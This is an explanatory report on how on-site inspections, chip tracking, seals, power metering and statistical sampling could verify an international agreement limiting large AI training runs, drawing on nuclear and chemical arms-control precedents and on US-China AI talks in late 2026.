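# On-site inspections for verifying an international AI agreement, and who should carry them out

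## What inspections would check in an AI agreement

An on-site inspection is a visit by outsiders to a facility to compare what is there with what the host state has reported. Nuclear, chemical and missile agreements have used such inspections for decades. Researchers now propose them for artificial intelligence (AI), so that governments could check each other's compliance if they agree to limit the largest AI projects or to tell each other about them. The two main candidates to carry out the inspections are officials of the rival government and the staff of an international body.

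No known AI agreement gives anyone a right to inspect, so claims about what inspectors could do inside an AI data centre are based on proposals and engineering estimates. What we know about how states treat inspectors comes from experience with weapons inspections, which may or may not apply to AI.

### Why the proposals look at hardware

Developers train an AI model by passing very large amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. A training run is this process from start to finish. Using the trained model to answer users' requests is called inference. Training and inference both run on specialised AI chips. An AI data centre is a building or campus that holds thousands of these chips in racks of servers, along with their power supply and cooling. Fast cables connect the chips so that many of them can share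 one job. The job that a set of chips is running is called its workload.

Compute means the computing work that goes into training or running AI, or the chips that supply it. The usual unit for the work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Some rough numbers show why a large training run needs an industrial site. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip in the class of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its rated peak, and a training run might get 40% of that in practice. The run then needs

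10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 chips working around the clock. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of servers, network and cooling, the site draws about 40 megawatts. These are assumed round figures, and newer chips would cut the count by a factor of two or more. That still leaves a large building with a heavy-duty grid connection.

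*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives several reasons to inspect compute. Frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, require it, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade. Large clusters are physical objects, so they are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Governments can restrict access to chips, and inspectors can count them. Few companies have enough chips to matter, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could examine the models themselves instead, but the Board judges current techniques for reading a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliable to another party.

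Chip manufacturing may not stay this concentrated. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was placing few orders for the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it is trying to develop its own. He thought the Chinese effort was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If that effort succeeds, monitors who watch only today's dominant manufacturer will miss a growing share of China's chips.

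### An example agreement

The running example is an imagined agreement whose parties must declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP and let the other parties monitor it. The United States and China sign first, and membership later grows to 20 states. Each party files a declaration, a formal report of its covered chips, data centres and large training runs. A covered chip is an AI chip powerful enough that the agreement requires states to declare it, and a declared site is a facility that a state has reported. States may carry out large runs, but leaving one off the declaration is a breach.

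The UN Board describes a reporting procedure that would suit such an agreement. A developer notifies its government, or a designated international body, before it trains a highly capable model. The company that supplies the compute then checks for that notice before it grants access to the chips. The Board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics.

The threshold of 10^26 FLOP is illustrative, and nothing below depends on the exact figure. Any compute threshold is a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, base their analysis on a limit on training compute. They explain that an ideal agreement might let a project proceed only after an international safety review, but the science of AI safety is too immature to determine what that review should require. A fixed compute limit becomes less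 strict every year, because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute. Scher and Thiergart also expect that governments may one day need to control inference or further training after the main run, which a limit on the size of the main run would not cover.

### What a visit can settle

A state that joins the example agreement claims that its declared chips are where it reported them, that those chips are not running a forbidden workload (here, an undeclared training run above the threshold), and that it has no undeclared cluster elsewhere. A physical visit alone can verify only the first claim.

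Inspectors could start on that task at once if they had permission to enter, because the technology already exists. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors visiting the data centre, counting the chips and installing security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. The cameras matter because a count shows only how many chips are there that day. The main alternative is to have each chip, or a small processor beside it, prove its location remotely, for instance by measuring how long its signals take to reach servers around the world. That would spare the host a visit, but it depends on a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. Anyone who extracts the key can fake the location, and Scher and Thiergart think that chips probably need better protection against tampering before inspectors could rely on this method.

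Inspectors walking between the racks cannot see what the chips are computing. To show that a site has not carried out a large undeclared run, its operator would have to account for the chips' time. Suppose a declared site has 50,000 chips of the kind described above, which supply 120 million chip-hours over 100 days. If inspectors can confirm that 80 million of those went on answering users' requests, 40 million remain unexplained. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 69 million, so the site could not have carried one out in that period if the evidence for the 80 million is sound.

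Getting sound evidence is the hard part, because it takes records, measurements or special hardware as well as the visit. Scher and Thiergart rate the whole task as difficult because they assume the cheater is a well-resourced state, not a careless company. They also point to distributed training, in which several sites train one model over long-distance links. Two sites with 40 million unexplained chip-hours each have 80 million between them, enough for a forbidden run. Inspectors therefore have to add up unexplained chip-hours across a whole country, and perhaps across borders. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium cluster that could take part. On the assumptions above, one cluster of that size would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Six working together would need a little over three months if the distance between them caused no loss.

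Visiting declared sites is almost useless for verifying that a country has no undeclared cluster, since the cluster would be somewhere else. Inspectors can establish whether a suspected building holds covered chips, but they cannot visit every building in a country. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can count on finding secret data centres and would put more effort into tracking the chips, starting when they leave the factory or on an agreed date. If production records show more chips than the declarations do, somebody has to explain the difference. Tracking works only to the extent that the supply chain is secure against smuggling. It also needs support from other measures, including staff interviews and whistleblower protection, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be effective for many kinds of claim.

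The UN Board takes a similar view of what could be checked soon: the amount of compute, its rough location, and how much is used for training or inference. It is more hopeful than Scher and Thiergart about using compute providers as go-betweens. The two documents are not fully independent, because Scher took part in the expert roundtable that informed the Board's brief. Neither document reports a trial in which inspectors tried to catch a determined cheat at a working data centre, so their judgements about feasibility are informed opinion.

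### Kinds of inspection

Arms control distinguishes between routine and challenge inspections. A routine inspection is a planned or randomly timed visit to a declared site, and it requires no suspicion of a breach. In the example agreement, routine inspections would check the chip counts and collect the evidence about workloads. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, declared or not, to settle a specific concern about compliance. Challenge inspections are more intrusive because they can reach undeclared sites, so the host may have to open a place that is unrelated to AI but holds other secrets.

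Inspections also differ in who employs the inspectors. In a state-run inspection, officials of one party inspect on the territory of another. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union sent teams to each other's missile bases under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In an international inspection, the inspectors work for an international body and answer to it rather than to a single state, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. An inspectorate is the national or international organisation that employs, trains and sends inspectors. Either type could in principle carry out both routine and challenge inspections.

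The number of parties affects this choice. With two members, state-run inspection involves two relationships, with Americans inspecting in China and Chinese inspecting in the United States. If each of 20 members may inspect every other, there are 380 (20 × 19), and most of the smaller members could not staff their share. But a two-party agreement would not cover data centres in third countries, where neither Washington nor Beijing could grant inspectors entry. The UN Board warns that developers can escape location-based checks by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in keeping AI chips concentrated in few countries, because fewer governments then have to agree.

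States also monitor each other from outside, without needing permission, using their own satellites, signals intelligence and other tools, known as national technical means. A satellite may detect a new substation and rows of cooling units beside an undeclared building, but it cannot show whether the building holds AI chips or other equipment that uses a lot of power. In the example agreement, such an image would be a reason to request a challenge inspection.

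### US-China talks as of December 2026

Talks between the United States and China, the two governments that would have to sign first, have not reached the question of what inspections would check. In Washington in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, which the US side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. War on the Rocks (2026), a defence-policy magazine, pointed out that neither arrangement has any means of verification or enforcement. It classed both as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings, like the US-Soviet hotline of 1963. The scope of the channel is also uncertain. A fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defines an "incident".

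The governments set the next exchange for November. Citing people close to the Chinese negotiators, the commentary account 玉渊谭天 expected it to cover a common grading of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework that would bring in more countries (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent, who leads for the United States, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither list included declarations of chips or visits to data centres.

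Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

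The dialogue was to follow on 27 November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), described that date as formally confirmed. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still treated the session as upcoming. It is unconfirmed whether the session took place or what it produced.

Near-term prospects for inspection rights look poor. Before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. War on the Rocks gave three reasons for doubt: AI has so many civilian uses that cheating is hard to detect, states do not want to disclose what their systems can do, and great powers have shown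 little interest in new arms control since New START, the last US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, expired in February 2026.

On 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers outside government set out three complementary approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research, testing and consultation with public authorities and industry.

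## Inspecting declared data centres

A routine inspection of an AI data centre would probably follow the order that nuclear inspectors use at a fuel plant. The inspectors read the state's inventory, count everything once, check the building against its plans, and install seals and cameras. On later visits they look for changes, compare records and write up what they find. The figures for data centres below are assumptions.

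### The declaration

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each of them reports how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it, including the fuel for civilian reactors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews five decades of such arrangements. Nearly all states agreed to disclose their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker infers that governments could be willing to disclose the locations of data centres too. That seems right for commercial sites, whose owners often advertise them, but it is less obvious for a secret military cluster. The superpowers revealed less than it seems by listing their bases, because each already had satellites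 tracking the other's weapons.

States keep their nuclear declarations up to date by reporting changes in each part of a facility within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened, according to Fischer and Szasz's chapter on safeguards (the IAEA's name for its inspection system). The agency received almost a million accounting entries in 2014, according to an IAEA (2015) factsheet.

In the example agreement, the declaration for a data centre would give its address, floor plan and power supply, and the model, serial number and owner of every covered chip. It would also list the site's large training runs, with the dates and number of chips used for each. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a registry of chip owners and locations in less than a year. Keeping it accurate would take steady work. At an assumed failure rate of 5% a year, a site with 100,000 chips would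 replace about 14 a day, so inspectors need a dated entry for each replacement, much like the monthly nuclear reports.

### The first full count

Someone then has to check that the opening inventory is accurate. IAEA inspectors count and weigh items, measure them with radiation detectors, and take small samples for laboratory analysis. The detectors measure the amount of nuclear material to within 1–10%, and laboratory analysis measures it to within 0.1–1%, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine.

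Chips are easier to account for than uranium or plutonium in one way, because inspectors can count them instead of weighing them. But they are harder to identify and check. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation that identifies them, while a chip sits under a heat sink inside a closed server, and a dead chip looks like a working one from outside.

Suppose the site has 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers, with eight chips in each. A team that takes ten minutes to open a server, read the eight serial numbers and close it needs about 2,100 hours for the whole site. Ten teams working eight-hour days would finish in 26 days. The operator's management software could list every serial number within minutes, but the host controls that software.

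Scher and Thiergart propose physically checking a random sample of the chips that should be in a data centre. Sampling makes sense for repeat visits, but there is a better case for checking every chip in the opening inventory, since an error there carries over into every later comparison. At a new data centre, this is easiest to do while the servers are being installed.

### Plans, seals and cameras

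Before the IAEA decides how to inspect a nuclear facility, the state fills in a questionnaire about the facility's design, and inspectors check the answers on site. According to IAEA training slides, the inspectors then work out how someone could divert material and divide the plant into material balance areas. Inspectors track what enters, leaves and stays in each area. A state that considers a plant sensitive can require the agency to read the design documents on the state's premises, and it can keep a commercially sensitive part of the plant closed to routine inspection.

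The design check is meant to rule out hidden rooms and hidden piping. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing the same at data centres, with visits during construction, so that nobody can build a hidden room for undeclared chips. Inspectors could also compare the electrical and cooling equipment with the declared chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the figure used earlier, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts. If inspectors found equipment for 200 megawatts, the surplus could supply about 43,000 more chips. The surplus may be innocent, since operators install spare capacity and build ahead of demand, but the host should be able to show which of these explains it.

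Each hall of a data centre could serve as a balance area, with the loading dock as the point of measurement. The chips present at the last count, plus deliveries, minus removals, should equal the chips present now.

Seals let inspectors repeat the full count less often. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, regard IAEA seals as the most significant precedent for inspecting hardware in detail. Each seal carries a unique identifier and shows visible damage if anyone opens the container. An inspector who finds the seal intact can accept the earlier measurement of the contents.

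Seals would be harder to use in a data centre than in a store of nuclear fuel. The IAEA applied more than 23,000 seals worldwide in 2014, and sealing every server at a single site of 100,000 chips would take 12,500. Sealing each rack of four servers instead would take 3,125, but technicians open racks all the time. With 1,400 chip replacements in 100 days, spread at random, they would open about 1,100 of the racks at least once. Because seals would be broken every day, inspectors would need to require technicians to fit a new seal from a numbered supply, log the old and new seal numbers, and do the work in view of a camera.

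The inspectors' own cameras would show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies chips. Scher and Thiergart also suggest joint monitoring of the doors through which equipment passes, which they think could be ready within two years. START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, set a precedent by providing for continuous monitoring of certain facilities. Watching a few doors may well be cheaper than maintaining thousands of seals, but a single lapse at one door casts doubt on the whole hall, a weakness that seals do not share.

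### Later visits

The IAEA bases how often it inspects a site on how quickly a state could turn the material there into a weapon. The training slides set a goal of detecting diversion within one month for fresh material that could go almost directly into a bomb, three months if that material has been in a reactor, and 12 months for material that needs much more processing. The equivalent for AI is the time a site needs to complete a forbidden run. On the assumptions used so far, 100,000 chips could do 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

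The closest model for the visit may be chemical industry inspections, because most AI data centres, like chemical plants, belong to companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects plants that make toxic chemicals or their ingredients. Its inspectors tour the plant, draw up a detailed plan, examine the site and review its records. They spend longer and check more thoroughly where the risk is higher, using three lists of chemicals ranked by threat. An AI inspectorate could similarly rank sites by how much compute they hold and how well they connect to other sites. The OPCW's experience shows that private firms can tolerate international inspectors examining their records. It is less informative about how to catch a state that is using a firm as cover.

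New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, is the best precedent for counting hardware. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Up to ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and up to eight were Type Two inspections, at places that held only non-deployed systems, such as storage and repair sites. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors confirmed how many reentry vehicles (the parts that carry warheads) sat on a deployed missile, counted the nuclear weapons on bombers, and verified that the other side had converted or eliminated weapons as it claimed. Each missile and bomber also had a unique identification number, which inspectors could compare with the declared list.

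A limited number of tightly scripted visits, focused on counting declared objects, would suit data centres quite well. An AI agreement would also need both types of visit, one to working data centres and the other to the warehouses, repair shops and recycling plants where chips go after they leave the racks.

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and neither side used its inspection rights again in the nearly six years before the treaty expired. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Perry World House (2026), a global-affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, names Russia's war in Ukraine and US worry about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to extending the treaty past February 2026.

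Baker judges the nuclear record favourably, with an important exception. The strongest versions of nuclear verification, including New START and the IAEA's later and more intrusive system, have had no known major failure, and they detected the few serious violations that states are known to have tried. Undiscovered violations would be missing from this record. The exception is the IAEA's earlier system, which concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably. An AI agreement that provided only for the visits described in this section would repeat the early IAEA's mistake of concentrating on declared facilities.

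### What inspectors would check at the racks

Wasil and colleagues list what a data-centre inspection might cover. The table gives a judgement on each item, drawing on their account of the state of the technology and on those by Scher and Thiergart and by Baker and colleagues.

| Item | What inspectors would do | Usable today? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifiers | Match serial numbers to the declared inventory | Yes for printed numbers. The secret keys inside chips may not be safe from a state that wants to copy them |
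| Approved chip models | Confirm that only permitted models are present | Yes, by opening servers |
| Computing capacity | Multiply the chip count by rated speed and compare with any limit | Yes, if the count is sound |
| Security measures | Check the protections that the agreement requires | Mostly, with specialist staff |
| Records of large training runs | Read the records and compare them with the declaration | The records exist, but the host writes them |
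| Activity logs | Compare what each chip did with its declared use | No. This needs chips whose logs the host cannot alter |
| Signs of tampering | Look for opened casings and altered parts | Partly. Seals exist, and tamper-evident packaging for chips may take one to five years |

The activity logs matter most for the example agreement, which is about training runs. In principle, each chip would record what it did, and inspectors would read the log to check whether the work stayed within the limits and whether the chip ran only licensed code. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that inspections probably cannot detect unauthorised training unless chips are required to keep such logs. They also list doctored logs as one way to defeat an inspection.

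Commercial chips already include some of the technology, such as secure boot, which is meant to ensure that a chip starts only with approved software. A chip running approved software could keep an accurate log and sign it with a secret key. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand attacks by a state. Lone researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading chip companies, and AI chip designers have commercial reasons to put speed first. Flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million chips, roughly the number that Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. An inspectorate set up soon would therefore have to check the host's logs against outside evidence.

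### Starting at the factory

To check whether a state's list of chips is complete, inspectors need a count from outside the declared sites, and the best place to get one is the factories that make the chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate the most advanced AI chips. There are tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small share of them hold AI chips. Inspectors who searched data centres for undeclared chips would spend most of their time in buildings full of ordinary servers, some of them running classified government networks that no state wants foreigners to see.

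Wasil and colleagues describe what inspectors could do at a chip factory. The newest chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Inspectors could check for these machines to learn what kinds of chip a plant can make, and use the number of machines and the floor area to work out an upper limit on its output. They could also take chips from the production line to confirm that they have any security features the agreement requires, or station staff at the plant permanently.

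The ceiling on a plant's output is only a loose guide to how many working chips it makes. If a plant processes 10,000 silicon wafers a month and each wafer has room for 60 large AI chips, the ceiling is 600,000 chips a month. Some of those chips are defective, and if 70% work, the plant ships 420,000. An error of five percentage points in that 70% would change the estimate by 30,000 chips a month, and about 29,000 are enough for a forbidden run in 100 days. Inspectors would therefore have to count finished chips as they leave the plant, and could use the floor area and the machines to check whether that count is plausible.

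From there they would follow the chips through packaging, server assembly and delivery, which Baker and colleagues call verifying the chain of custody. The inspectorate confirms the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture until destruction, and could exempt people who own only a few. Routine visits to data centres are part of this process, and inspectors should be able to trace a serial number they read in a rack back to a factory record.

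Scher and Thiergart would track chips before searching for data centres, mainly because distributed training can split a run across several sites. Google has already trained a commercial model, Gemini Ultra, this way, although its data centres had very fast connections. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run uses 100,000 chips spread across 20 sites of 5,000. They estimate that each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts, so a 6-megawatt site would not stand out. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a site with the same computing power would need only 2.3 megawatts after two years.

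Splitting a run in this way slows it down, because the sites wait for each other's data. Scher and Thiergart think a state prepared to cheat would accept a penalty of perhaps 30%. If they are right, an agreement that required declarations only from sites with more than 50,000 chips would leave out the sites that a cheating state would use. To cover those sites, inspectors would have to visit many more places, most of them small. Scher and Thiergart accept that searching for undeclared data centres could work if only very large ones mattered.

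Tracking chips from the factory misses the millions of AI chips already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where those are. States would have to declare them, and inspectors could check the declarations against sales records, customs data and whistleblowers' reports, though with less certainty than for chips tracked from the start. The method also depends on inspecting every relevant factory. As China builds up its own chip industry, inspectors would need access to Chinese plants as well as TSMC's, and China may guard its plants more closely than its data centres.

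### Inspections among other kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification in a RAND working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews and had not been peer reviewed. They define a layer as a set of methods that could verify a whole agreement by itself if fully built. One layer consists of security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices outside the chips: network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and analogue sensors, which measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

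Baker and colleagues give on-site inspectors supporting jobs, and do not count inspection as one of the six layers. Each layer has to answer four questions: whether the declared work happened as declared, whether it complies with the rules, whether the declared chips did any large job that the state left out, and whether there are undeclared chips elsewhere. Inspectors cannot fully answer any of these by looking at a rack. They can confirm where chips are, which helps establish whether others are undeclared, and examine a sample of sensors and sealed enclosures for tampering, which makes the readings from those devices credible. The paper lists cameras, design checks and visits to suspected sites as supplementary methods, because each is either narrow in scope or possible to evade.

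The paper's reasoning about weak points shows why counting chips more carefully eventually adds little. A state that wants to cheat will choose the method it is least likely to be caught using. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing that chips have gone missing, but only a 20% chance of noticing a forbidden run on chips that never moved. A cheating state would leave the chips in place, and the agreement would have about a 20% chance of catching it, even if inspectors raised their chance of noticing missing chips to 99%.

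Some layers are much closer to ready than others. States could start whistleblower programmes and staff interviews soon, though Baker and colleagues are unsure how well these would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team. The taps, sensors and chip features still need research, as do the methods for interpreting what they record. Installation is also a big job. The example site would need 100,000 sensors to have one for each chip, or 3,125 to have one for each rack, with a wider margin of error.

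An inspectorate that started work in the next year or two would therefore use serial-number lists, seals, cameras and ordinary power meters, and would interview staff.

### A visit to a site with 100,000 chips

Suppose inspectors return to the example site 100 days after the first full count. The operator has reported removing 1,400 failed chips and installing 1,400 replacements, so the total should still be 100,000. The inspectors first check the delivery notes and loading dock footage, which match the reported numbers for chips both arriving and leaving.

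The inspectors then choose 300 of the 12,500 servers at random and open them, which gives 2,400 chips to read. The number they need to open depends on how large a shortfall they need to catch. At ten minutes a server, five teams finish in ten hours. This is not unusually long, since the IAEA's 2014 figures average just under five days in the field for each inspection. The interruption could be a bigger problem for the host. In a large training run the chips work in step, and taking one server out can halt the whole job. The inspectors would probably have to open servers at moments when the job can pause, without letting the host choose the servers.

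Since 1.4% of the chips at the site are new, about 34 of the 2,400 should have serial numbers that were not there at the first count. The inspectors find 34, and the repair records explain 31 of them. Of the other three, one is a typing error with two digits swapped. The second belongs to a chip from another hall. Nobody logged the move, but the other hall's records confirm it. The state has also declared the third serial number at a second site. Two genuine chips should not share a number, so either one of the declarations is wrong or someone has copied a chip's identity. The inspectors need to see the chip at the second site quickly, before anyone can hide the discrepancy.

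A simple count would have missed this, because the total was right. The total would also have been right if someone had replaced working chips with dead ones, so inspectors might also ask the operator to run a short test on the sampled servers to show that the chips can compute.

The inspectors then check the seals. Technicians have opened about 1,100 racks since the first count, and the numbers on the replacement seals match the log for all but one. That rack has a broken seal and no repair record, and the camera covering it lost six hours of footage in the same week. Either fault alone would be unremarkable, but because they coincide, the inspectors check all 32 chips in that rack against the inventory, then every chip in the other racks the camera covers. If they all match, no chips are missing, and the inspectors record the broken seal and lost footage as unexplained.

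Finally they compare the site's electricity use with its logs. Over 100 days the site has 240 million chip-hours available. According to the logs, chips were busy for 160 million of these and idle for 80 million. Assume that a busy chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts and an idle one for 0.5, including cooling and other overheads. The site should then have used

(160 million × 1.4) + (80 million × 0.5) = 264 million kilowatt-hours.

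The meter reads 330 million kilowatt-hours, which leaves 66 million unexplained. A chip that is working while the log records it as idle uses an extra 0.9 kilowatt-hours per hour, so the unexplained energy corresponds to about 73 million chip-hours. That is enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which needs 69 million.

This apparent evidence of a forbidden run depends on the assumed power figures. If a busy chip actually accounts for 1.5 kilowatts, the expected total rises to 280 million kilowatt-hours. The unexplained 50 million then correspond to 50 million chip-hours, well short of a forbidden run. Hot weather or an ageing cooling system could cause a 7% error in this one assumption, which is enough to change the conclusion. Inspectors could reduce the error by metering some racks while those racks run a known job. Baker and colleagues list better modelling of how much power a given job should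 draw as an open research problem.

Even if a site's power meter readings matched its logs exactly, inspectors could not rule out that it had trained a forbidden model. Chips use power both for training and for answering users' requests, so if the operator logged the training as inference, the total might still look about right. To detect this, inspectors would have to check what the chips were computing, ideally without seeing the code or the data.

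### The written finding

IAEA safeguards agreements prescribe wording that would fit this case. For each material balance area, the agency states how much material it could not account for over a given period and how accurate that figure is. It does not have to establish what the state did with the material. In 2014 it sent governments almost 3,000 statements and reports on safeguards.

A report on the example site could follow the same form. It would list one serial number the state declared twice, one seal broken without a record, six hours of missing footage, and between 50 and 73 million chip-hours unaccounted for, depending on how much power a busy chip draws. It would also give the sample size and calibration method so that other governments could redo the calculations. Any accusation should go in a separate document.

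The report should also be limited to what the inspectors had access to. The IAEA's yearly conclusions differ in this way, depending on the type of agreement a state has signed. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, 174 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements that year. In 129 of them, an additional protocol gave inspectors more information and access to more places, which allowed the agency to offer assurances that there was no undeclared nuclear material. An AI inspectorate with access only to declared data centres would be in the same position as the IAEA in the other 45 states. It could vouch for the chips on the state's list but couldn't say whether there were others.

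## How often to inspect and how many chips to count

Inspectors need to visit a declared site often enough to discover a breach before the state completes it, and to check enough chips on each visit to notice if a dangerous number are missing. Both figures can be calculated once governments have decided how large a breach they want to catch and what risk of missing it they can accept. The chip numbers below are the same assumed round figures as before.

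### How long a forbidden run takes

A forbidden run needs 69 million chip-hours, so it takes about 29 days at a site with 100,000 chips and about 290 days at one with 10,000. Chips 2.5 times as fast would cut the 29 days to 12, so an inspectorate would have to revise its schedule whenever a large site upgraded.

If inspectors visit on the same date every year, any site with more than about 7,900 chips can start and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP between visits. The industry builds much larger sites, some with 100,000 chips, and Baker and colleagues treat thousands of chips running for several months as the scale that an agreement would need to oversee. Fixed yearly visits are therefore not enough to rule out such a run at most of the sites an agreement would need to oversee, unless inspectors can also establish what the chips did between visits.

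Governments also need time to react. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) explains that the IAEA aims for "timely detection" and for deterrence through the risk of early detection. Suppose inspectors need ten days to analyse their findings and governments need another ten to respond. To stop a run at the 100,000-chip site before it ends, inspectors would have to visit every nine days, or about 40 times a year. By comparison, New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year for the other's entire arsenal. At the 10,000-chip site, a visit every nine months would be enough.

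Surprise visits can easily miss a training run. If inspectors visit the larger site once a year on a random date, they have an 8% chance of arriving during a particular 29-day run. Twelve visits a year on independent random dates would raise the chance to 63%, and reaching 95% would take about 37. Even inspectors who arrived during the run might see nothing suspicious, because developers routinely save a run's progress, so an operator could pause it when inspectors arrived and resume it after they left.

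Large sites therefore need continuous monitoring, or logs that the host cannot alter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that physical inspection takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Tamper-proof logs would make the date of a visit less important, because inspectors could still find evidence of a March training run in June. By June, though, the state would have the finished model and could have copied its weights elsewhere. To stop a run in progress, inspectors would need to receive the logs every few days.

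The logs would also have to be nearly complete. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses secure devices, attached to AI chips, that could produce verifiable records of the chips' work. It argues that if such records cover all or nearly all the significant workloads in a data centre, the operator can credibly claim that no significant forbidden workload ran there. In the example agreement, a site with 100,000 chips supplies 876 million chip-hours a year, and a forbidden run takes 69 million, or 7.9% of them. To rule out a forbidden run at one such site, the records would have to account for more than 92% of its chip-hours. If three such sites could share a run, the records would have to account for more than 97% at each.

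### How many chips to check

Nobody needs to read every serial number on every visit. Suppose a site has N declared chips, D of them are missing, and inspectors check n at random. Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of being on the inspectors' list, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping. The chance that all D escape is about (1 − n/N)^D. If β is the chance of missing the breach that governments will accept, setting the two equal gives

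n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D)).

With 100,000 declared chips and β = 5%, inspectors need about 300 checks to catch a shortfall of 1,000 chips and about 2,950 to catch a shortfall of 100. These figures are approximate because they assume that each missing chip escapes detection independently. The IAEA also uses an approximation to set its sample sizes. IAEA statisticians Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that this approximation never adds more than three unnecessary samples in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards.

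| Missing chips (of 100,000) | Time those chips alone need for 10^26 FLOP | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 30 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 300 | 460 |
| 100 | 79 years | 2,950 | 4,500 |

Small shortfalls take many checks to detect, but they are also much less dangerous. A hundred stolen chips would need 79 years to complete the forbidden run. They matter if a state takes 100 from each of 100 sites and combines them. Inspectors can catch this with 30 checks at each site, rather than 2,950. Their chance of finding at least one missing chip is then 95%, the same as if the state had taken all 10,000 from one site. Spreading the theft therefore doesn't help the state avoid detection, as long as inspectors sample every site at the same rate and follow up on even a single missing chip.

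A state that cheats can gain if some parts of the system get weaker checks. Bevill and colleagues work through an example, with invented but realistic figures, in which a state can take uranium from three groups of cylinders at an enrichment plant. Its best plan is to take about a fifth of what it needs from the depleted uranium and the rest from the enriched uranium. The inspectors' chance of noticing is then only 11.2%, far below the 95% in the table above.

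The formula also assumes that every chip is equally likely to be checked. If the host can keep inspectors out of one hall, it can remove chips only from that hall, and checks elsewhere will never reveal the loss. Inspectors should therefore draw the sample themselves, from the declared list, after they arrive. Each side could supply part of the random number used for the draw, so that the host can be sure the inspectors are not picking chips to get a look at something secret.

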